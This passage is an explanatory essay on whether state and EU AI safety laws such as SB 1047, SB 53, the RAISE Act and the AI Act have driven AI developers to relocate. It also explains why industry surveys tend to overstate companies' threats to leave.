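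OpenAI gave a similar warning in 2024 about California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. It wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Bloomberg reported that the company had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices because of regulatory uncertainty. Wiener replied that leaving would not help, since the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody knows who would have left.

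### What companies did

Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic backed SB 53, the lighter law that followed a year later, and that OpenAI did not endorse it. In October 2025, a month after Newsom signed the law, OpenAI committed to staying in California. The commitment was part of an agreement with the state's attorney general over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, so the company had a reason to stay that was unrelated to SB 53.

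OpenAI has since proposed that Congress adopt the main state laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, nationwide and then bar states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A company planning to avoid these rules by moving to another state would be unlikely to ask for them nationwide, though it would benefit from having a single set of rules.

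Moving staff would achieve little. Cooley notes that the RAISE Act covers models that operate even partly in New York, wherever the developer is based. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, though California courts generally presume that state law does not apply to conduct outside the state. Newsom's new proposal would be a better test of the warnings about SB 1047, because it brings back the idea of an emergency shutdown, which CSIS had found in none of the newer state bills.

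In Europe, most leading Western developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the code of practice for general-purpose models in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act, but it did not leave the European market. Signing had advantages, and Slaughter and May describe pressure from the AI Office and from competitors' decisions to sign, so a signature does not show that a company thought the rules reasonable.

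The French developer Mistral lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models. In July 2025 its chief executive joined other business leaders in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, and the company agreed to sign the code the same month. It has stayed in Paris and is investing in a large data centre nearby. Mistral might have grown faster without the Act, but it does not appear to be preparing to leave.

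Several companies have delayed or withheld products in the EU. Google delayed its chatbot Bard there in 2023 over data protection, and Apple cited competition law when it delayed its AI features in 2024. Meta, which was then in dispute with regulators over the use of personal data, withheld some Llama models that can process images and blamed Europe's "unpredictable" regulation. These decisions affected European customers but did not move any development elsewhere, and the AI Act was not the main stated reason for any of them.

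The law firm Slaughter and May expects the Act itself to delay some features, because a developer outside the EU cannot always control where its system's output ends up. The firm also cites a contrary case, in which Anthropic introduced watermarks in its models' text worldwide and linked the change to the Act, which fits the theory of the Brussels effect. Anthropic may have made the change worldwide partly because running a separate version for Europe would use too much computing power.

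There seems to be no documented case of a leading developer moving a research team out of the EU because of the Act, or out of California because of SB 53. OpenAI opened a research office in Zurich, outside the EU, in late 2024, but it did so after hiring three Google DeepMind researchers who already worked there.

### Why surveys overstate exit

A company that says in a survey that it may leave faces no penalty if it stays. While legislators are still negotiating, the answer may help it win a weaker law. Moving means replacing staff, finding new premises and perhaps losing customers, so many companies that seriously consider leaving will decide against it. Companies most worried about a law are also more likely to answer a survey about it, particularly one sent by an industry group.

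Legislators may also respond to the threats. California replaced SB 1047 with a lighter law, and the EU postponed its high-risk duties. Companies stayed under the weaker rules, but this does not prove that they were bluffing about leaving under the stricter ones.

Surveys of existing companies can also miss some of the effect. A founder who starts her company in London rather than Berlin because of the Act has not relocated it, and a survey of European start-ups would not reach her. Researchers could compare where new AI companies register before and after the high-risk duties begin, using software companies outside the high-risk categories as a comparison group. They could also return to appliedAI's 113 start-ups in 2028 and count how many of the 18 that considered stopping or leaving have moved.
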